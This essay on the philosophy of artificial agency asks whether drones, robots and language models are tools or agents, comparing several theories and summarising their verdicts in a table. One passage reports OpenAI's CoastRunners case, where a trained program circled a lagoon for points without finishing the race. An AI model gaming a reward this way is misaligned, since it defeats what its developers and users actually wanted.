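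Many models can also use software tools by writing a request that another program carries out. Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 5 March to 6 June. The model sends a date calculator "05/03" and "06/06", and the calculator reads the first date as 3 May and returns 34. April and May alone have 61 days, so the model sends the request again with the months spelled out and gets 93. The model has used feedback to correct the calculator's result, but the calculator is still a tool because the model controls it only by writing, much as Velleman's player controls his avatar only by pressing keys.

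*Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system for controlling a robot arm with a model that processes pictures and text. The model can consult a partial description of the arm, including how its joints connect and what is attached to its end. After a movement, the system supports checks of what happened. If the evidence contradicts part of the description, the system can stop using that part until it has tested a replacement.

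This is much closer to having a body than sending dates to a calculator is, because the system tracks where the arm is and what it can reach. But the description of the arm is separate from the language model. If engineers could connect the same model to a different arm with a new description, the first arm would be more like a racket that a player has put down.

For bodily control to be reflexive, a limb must be both part of the individual and under its control. A language model controls the text it produces, but that text isn't part of it. The chips that run the model are perhaps more plausibly part of it, but it doesn't move them as a person moves an arm, and they are more like a person's neurons. A humanoid robot comes closer to meeting both conditions if its controller is built into one body and keeps adjusting as that body changes.

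### Copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. The copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each has its own conversation and gets its own results from tools. One could say that the weights define a single agent that acts in thousands of places, or that each copy is a separate agent.

G. and Lindsey found that a model is more certain when it reads text that it generated earlier, and that this certainty depends on its weights. A second copy with the same weights would presumably respond to the first copy's text in the same way. Being unable to tell their texts apart would not make the copies a single agent, just as identical twins who mixed up recordings of their own voices would still be two people.

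Control gives a better reason to count the copies separately. If two copies are working out dates and only one receives the wrong answer, 34, only that copy can correct its request. They are like Hubert and Yorick after their thoughts diverged, except that each copy steers its own conversation instead of competing for one body.

Copies that exchange messages are harder to count. They might pool what they learn and act on it together, like the crew of Ismael's ship, though those sailors are still separate agents. If most of the copies joined an attack and the rest didn't, that wouldn't prove they were separate agents, since a person can do something with one hand and not the other. It would matter more whether what one copy learned changed what the others did, and whether any copy could still act differently after hearing from the rest.

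## What the accounts imply for artificial agency

It makes no sense to ask how many agents a thousand copies of a language model are unless one copy can be an agent. Philosophers can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they have different criteria for agency.

Suppose the woman uses three machines. She flies her drone from a console. She tells a household robot to bring her a cup from the kitchen, and the robot works out its own route and grip. She asks a language model to book her a train to Edinburgh for under £60, and the model searches timetables, compares fares and fills in the booking form by writing requests to other programs. The drone looks like a tool, but the robot and the model do things she might otherwise have asked her colleague to do.

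### Success by the machine's own standard

On Kelley's theory, the robot acts only if it succeeds by its own standard. It must represent bringing the cup as something to be done, and that representation must be the robot's own. She doubts that a heating and ventilation system meets either requirement. The system may have no aims, even though people talk as if it did, and any aims it does have may belong to whoever built it.

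The aims needn't be conscious. When a golfer swings, her motor system represents details of the stroke that she never thinks about, and Kelley counts these as her aims because they serve a conscious one. A robot may have no conscious aim for its motor commands to serve. But Kelley allows that someone can sabotage a friendship from an unconscious motive, and that the motive can be her own if it is deeply integrated with the rest of her.

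Engineers could check whether a robot's goals are integrated in a similar way. The goal of bringing a cup might affect where the robot points its camera, which routes it considers and what it does when the cup slips, whereas a thermostat's setting affects only one switch. There would then be more reason to say that the robot has an aim of its own than to say that the thermostat does. Integration may not be enough, though, because Kelley leaves open what makes an aim belong to an individual.

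### What the machine settles and where it steers

Steward thinks an agent settles some of what its body does, so some things are up to the agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a cat. It is up to the cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. They think it isn't up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores.

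A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in time. Instead, NASA's engineers can give the Perseverance rover a destination, and its software picks a path using pictures from its cameras.

Steward could answer that if the software always picks the same path from the same pictures, the rover has nothing left to settle. Making the software partly random wouldn't help. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that the random draw behind a language model's words isn't a choice. That seems right, because if a woman tosses a coin to decide between tea and coffee, she has chosen to toss it, but the coin settles what she drinks.

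Steward's dog raises the same problem, though. If nothing fixed in advance that the dog would go through the gate, one can ask why it wasn't just chance that it did. Steward answers that the dog itself settled it. She would then need a reason not to say the same of a robot with some randomness in it, and the reason can't just be that robots aren't animals. The rover has a better claim to settle its path in the weaker sense of "settle", which depends only on what an animal wants and notices. It would have turned left if its cameras had shown a rock on the right, so it settles its path in this sense if its destination counts as something it wants.

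Dennett's distinction between local and remote control gives a clearer answer. The rover steers itself round rocks, while the engineers choose where it goes. Dennett requires a controller to have desires or something like them, but, as Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, he thinks a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. Someone who knows the rover's destination can predict that it will return to its route after a detour. This low standard makes Dennett's account one of the easiest for a machine to satisfy.

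### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactivists trace agency to the way living things keep themselves alive. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009), and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets them all. It has individuality because it continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. It has norms because sugar helps it keep going and poisons don't, whatever anybody else wants. It also has interactional asymmetry, which means that it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, because it regulates how it swims and doesn't just drift.

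*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models. A model fails the first because it doesn't make or maintain itself. Once training ends, its weights stay the same whatever it writes. It fails the second because engineers chose the measure of error used to train it. It partly meets the third because, although a prompt starts it, what it writes affects what it writes next, and memory and software tools increase this effect. The paper concludes that a language model performs operations rather than actions, though people can interpret those operations as having a purpose.

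They also take it as a sign of missing norms that these models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. This is too strong, because the model that wrote "canoeberra" corrected itself unprompted. Enactivists could reply that noticing an error isn't the same as caring about it, since nothing goes badly for the model if it gives the wrong capital.

A bacterium has to keep acting in order to exist, because it usually dies and falls apart if it runs out of energy. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, but its existence doesn't depend on this. If it gets stuck under a sofa and its battery runs out, its owner can charge it a month later and it will work as before.

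Kelley would sort these cases differently. She distinguishes the actions that interest her from what paramecia do, because biological needs set the standards paramecia meet. On her theory, a robot that represents the cup as something to fetch could therefore act, while a bacterium that represents nothing could not.

The enactive conditions look too strict when applied to someone who doesn't need to keep herself alive. A woman who couldn't be injured and never needed food could still raise her arm to wave at a friend. A patient on a ventilator can also wave, although machines and nurses are keeping her alive.

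Barandiaran and Almendros answer these cases by arguing that a self-sustaining network of habits can also make someone an individual with norms. A person who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right, and that struggle helps keep her a philosopher. On this view, the woman who can't starve can be such an individual, and so, at least in principle, can a robot that isn't alive. If a robot kept learning throughout its existence, and lost its ways of moving unless it used them, its habits might sustain one another too. A language model whose weights stay fixed while it works wouldn't meet even this version of the condition.

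### Agency without a body

In *Agency and Embodiment* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that agents can act without a body in the ordinary sense. He breaks the usual idea of embodied action into three assumptions and argues that we can give up each of them. Each one we give up allows a different kind of disembodied action, and he finds examples in groups, in people's interactions with machines and in virtual worlds. A company, for instance, can cut its prices even though it has no body of its own.

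The argument shows that an agent's physical means of affecting things needn't be its own limbs. It doesn't show that an agent can do without such means, since even a company needs somebody to change the price list. This is enough to answer the objection that the language model can't be an agent because it has no arms. The model lacks bodily control, but it can buy a ticket through a booking program, much as the company can cut a price through a clerk.

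Other philosophers think bodies matter because engaging with the world draws on an agent's bodily capacities, both when it acquires a skill and when it uses one. Gangopadhyay and Pichler (2024) use the term "embodied cognitive agency" for such views. A language model learned about cups from text by people who had held them, which may explain some of its mistakes about cups. But booking a train takes few bodily skills, even when a person does it.

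#### Independent software and believable software

People can also mistake a lifelike manner for agency. Velleman discusses two qualities that designers want in "synthetic agents". Software is rationally independent if it can work out for itself how to do some kind of open-ended task, by adopting goals, testing strategies and revising plans. It is believable if it gives the impression of being a person.

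Researchers at the University of Memphis designed a program to do the job of a US Navy "detailer", who negotiates by email with sailors about their next posting. The program had to find a posting that suited each sailor's skills, preferences and family needs. The Navy also wanted sailors to forget they were writing to a computer, so the designers made the program respond impatiently to anyone who got in touch at the last moment.

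A cartoon character can be believable without doing anything. Two Disney animators recalled that a dog in one of the studio's films seemed to come to life when it looked into the camera and snorted. Velleman thinks this worked because the dog appeared to be communicating with the audience, though it was only a series of drawings. By contrast, a program that schedules a factory's deliveries may be quite independent without anyone taking it for a person.

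A language model's friendly tone is poor evidence that it is an agent. Better evidence would be the model finding a slower train within the budget when the 9 o'clock train sells out during booking.

### Agents to a degree

Some philosophers defend a modest kind of agency that existing machines can have. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent can depend on how it learned. In supervised learning, a program adjusts its output to match correct answers supplied to it, while in reinforcement learning it learns from rewards. Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, but Butlin counts only systems trained by reinforcement as agents, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is useful for.

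Language models have usually had both kinds of training, or something close to it. A model first learns to predict text by comparing its guesses with the words that come next. Developers then train it further with rewards, for example for answers that people like or for good steps in reasoning. The later training could turn a text predictor into an agent by Butlin's criterion. The case for agency would be stronger if developers had rewarded the model for completing a task with several steps, such as booking a train, than if they had only rewarded single replies that sounded helpful.

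Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that some of these systems may act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead. The household robot might predict that going left leads to a closed door and going right leads to the kitchen, and go right for that reason. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), published in *Mind & Language*, takes a similar view. It defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and allows that artificial systems can have this ability.

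Dung thinks that acting for reasons takes more than this. Calculations inside a woman's motor system aren't her reasons for reaching for a cup, because she can't reflect on them. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are simpler ways to act for reasons.

This is one of five features that Dung uses to describe how much agency a system has, and of what sort.

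1. Goal-directedness is seeking certain states in many different situations and maintaining them when something interferes. A chess program has some, but a pocket calculator has none.
2. Autonomy is starting one's own activity and relying on learning more than on what a designer built in.
3. Efficacy is affecting the world without somebody else having to step in.
4. Planning is taking steps for the sake of what they make possible later.
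5. Intentionality is acting for reasons.

In Dung's view, a system with no goal-directedness isn't an agent, but the other four features of agency can vary separately. A woman with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores highly on everything else. A robot that stacks crates has more efficacy but less of the other features. Dung would say that one has more agency than the other only if it does at least as well on all five features and better on at least one, so neither has more agency here.

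Experimenters can also test for a more demanding kind of goal-directedness. In a classic experiment, they train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less often before it can learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, it is taking the value of the result into account, whereas if it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Someone could test the household robot similarly by telling it that the woman no longer wants the cup and seeing whether it stops.

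#### How the verdict on language models has changed

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents. On their account, an agent's actions and goals must depend on its own history, abilities and surroundings, and its actions must change these in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found parts of this in two systems. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built the first, a simulated village called Smallville where a language model ran each character. The characters kept a growing record of their experiences, summarized it from time to time and planned their days. When the researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's party, she invited others, and some changed their plans to go. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could be called genuine agents inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues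 had made no such claim. The second system, Coscientist, could search the web, write code and direct real laboratory equipment to carry out a requested chemical reaction. But it kept no memory from one experiment to the next, so Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged it to be more like a tool.

Forgetting is a weak reason for that verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain his lost agency. Yet Leonard can still act on purpose, such as by driving a car or opening a door, even though he can't carry out long plans without help. Developers have also given models something like his notes by adding systems that store and reorganise summaries of earlier work, so fewer current systems would fail on this point.

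More recent writers still disagree, mostly about what agency requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats language models that can observe, reflect and plan as having a structure familiar from everyday psychology. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) judges systems by what they do and finds that those built on large models show more agency than any earlier kind of AI, though they have no intentionality of their own. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) describes critics who think such systems only mimic agency, because they have no goals apart from their prompts.

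Needing a prompt doesn't seem to rule out agency. A firefighter may wait in the station until the bell rings, but he is certainly acting once he gets to the fire. Critics can fairly reply that he also has goals between alarms, whereas a language model that does nothing between requests may have goals only while it is carrying one out.

### Whose aims are they?

Even if a machine pursues a goal, one can object that the goal isn't its own. A robot fetches a cup because engineers built it to do what people ask and a woman asked for the cup. On this objection, the aims belong to the engineers and the woman, and the robot is only a complicated tool. Keshet similarly argues that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived. A road sign's meaning is derived in this sense, since it means "no entry" only because people use it that way.

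People's aims have outside sources too. Evolution made them hungry, and their parents taught them which foods to like. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that every autonomous system starts with goals that something else gave it, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature". The source can even be someone with a plan. Suppose a couple have a son because they want somebody to take over the farm, and they bring him up to love farming. When he gets up at five to milk the cows, he is doing both what they intended and what he wants.

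Machines can also acquire goals that their makers never had. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The programmers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which it could earn by hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could go round in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored more than human players usually did.

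Nobody wanted the boat to go round in circles, so that goal can't simply have belonged to the makers. The program timed its turns to meet the targets, which distinguishes the circling from a malfunction. A bread machine that burns a loaf doesn't adjust what it does to keep burning bread. If the program had a goal at all, the goal was its own.

The comparison with people is weaker in other ways. Evolution has no aims, so a person's hunger can't really be evolution's aim instead of hers, whereas engineers do have aims and can keep changing a machine until it does what they want. The farmer's son may come to hate cows, and his parents can't then retrain him overnight, but a developer who dislikes what a model does can often retrain it that quickly. This makes the model's aims less secure than the son's, but it doesn't show that they now belong to the developer, just as a man's aims are still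 his own even if someone could brainwash him tomorrow.

A more serious difference is that many machines have few goals beyond their current task. Animals develop new goals from the ones they started with. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil mention capuchin monkeys, which learn from others to crack open food with stones and may then try cracking other things. The farmer's son's wish to farm has to compete with his friends, his debts and his bad back. The language model booking a train may adopt the goal of finding a cheaper route through York, but it will usually drop that goal when the booking is complete. The household robot has no other goals competing with its task. So the objection that a machine's aims are borrowed is wrong about where aims must come from, but many machines still have too few lasting aims to be much like a colleague.

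### Experience and moral status

A machine could be an agent without being conscious. None of Dung's five features of agency includes experience by definition, and he leaves open whether something could fully have all five without feeling anything. Treating agency separately from consciousness is useful because researchers can observe whether a robot finds another route to the kitchen, but they have no agreed test for whether it feels frustrated.

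Showing that a robot is an agent wouldn't by itself show that anyone could wrong it. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He says that sentience is arguably enough to make something matter morally for its own sake, and that it may be necessary. A newborn baby can suffer even though it controls very little. A robot may control its arm well and still be unable to suffer.

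Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent to make commitments and to own what it does, and that language models do neither. Even if he is right, the models might still act without being morally responsible. Dogs act, though we don't think they commit themselves to anything by doing so.

### Tool or separate agent?

The defenders of these accounts don't discuss exactly the three machines the woman uses, but their requirements imply fairly clear verdicts. The table shows whether the machine itself counts as acting under each account.

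| Account | Piloted drone | Robot fetching a cup | Language model booking a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | No, unless keeping level is an aim of its own | Yes, if its goals belong to it | Yes, if its goals belong to it |
| Steward | No | No, if its software fixes what it does | No, if its software or chance fixes what it writes |
| Dennett | It controls only its balance | It controls its route and grip | It controls the steps of the booking |
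| Barandiaran and Almendros | No | No, unless it sustains itself | No |
| Butlin | No, if engineers programmed its responses | Yes, if it learned by reinforcement | Perhaps, because of its later training |
| Dung | Very slightly, in keeping level | Yes, with high efficacy | Yes, with some planning, and efficacy through its tools |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No | Only if it builds up a history and forms new goals | Only if it builds up a history and forms new goals |

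Himmelreich's argument removes one objection to counting the language model as an agent, which is that it has no body. The other objections remain, so the argument alone doesn't settle whether the model is an agent.

The woman uses the drone as a tool. It corrects for gusts without her help, but it stops holding its position as soon as she moves the stick. On Kelley's theory, she controls the drone's movements, but only her control over her thumbs is reflexive.

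She gives the robot an instruction and leaves the movements to it. If a chair is in the way, the robot goes round it, perhaps without her ever knowing. Of the three machines, it comes closest to having bodily control. It still falls short of her colleague because it has no aims that could lead it to refuse, and is more like a sheepdog with no interest in hares. On the accounts under which the robot can act, she is directing a separate agent, though one with very few aims. On the enactive account, she is using a machine that runs by itself. If she took over its arm with a joystick, the robot would become a tool until she let go.

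The language model has less of a body than the robot but may understand more of what she wants. Suppose it finds a ticket for £58 with a five-minute change at York and a direct one for £64. Without being told to consider this, it might ask whether she would pay £4 over her limit to avoid the risk of missing a connection. A model may also refuse a request because its developers trained it to, for example if she asks it to pay with a card it has reason to think she stole. It then isn't simply serving her aims. The same is true of a vending machine that rejects a customer's foreign coin, but a model can sometimes take a person's explanation into account, which the machine can't do.

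She is therefore directing the model more than using it as a tool. It is harder to say whether the model is a separate agent. Judged by what it does, it is one to a limited degree while the task lasts, since it pursues a goal, works out for itself how to reach it and corrects its course. The weakest part of the case is still whether the goal is the model's own, and someone who thinks an agent must have something at stake will deny that it is.

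Even if the model isn't an agent, it differs from a tool such as a racket. Barandiaran and Almendros call it an automaton, a machine that can complete complicated operations without anyone stepping in, and they point out that people can give it goals in ordinary language. The woman can stop a tennis stroke by stopping her arm, but if she changes her mind about Edinburgh, she has to tell the model before it buys the ticket.
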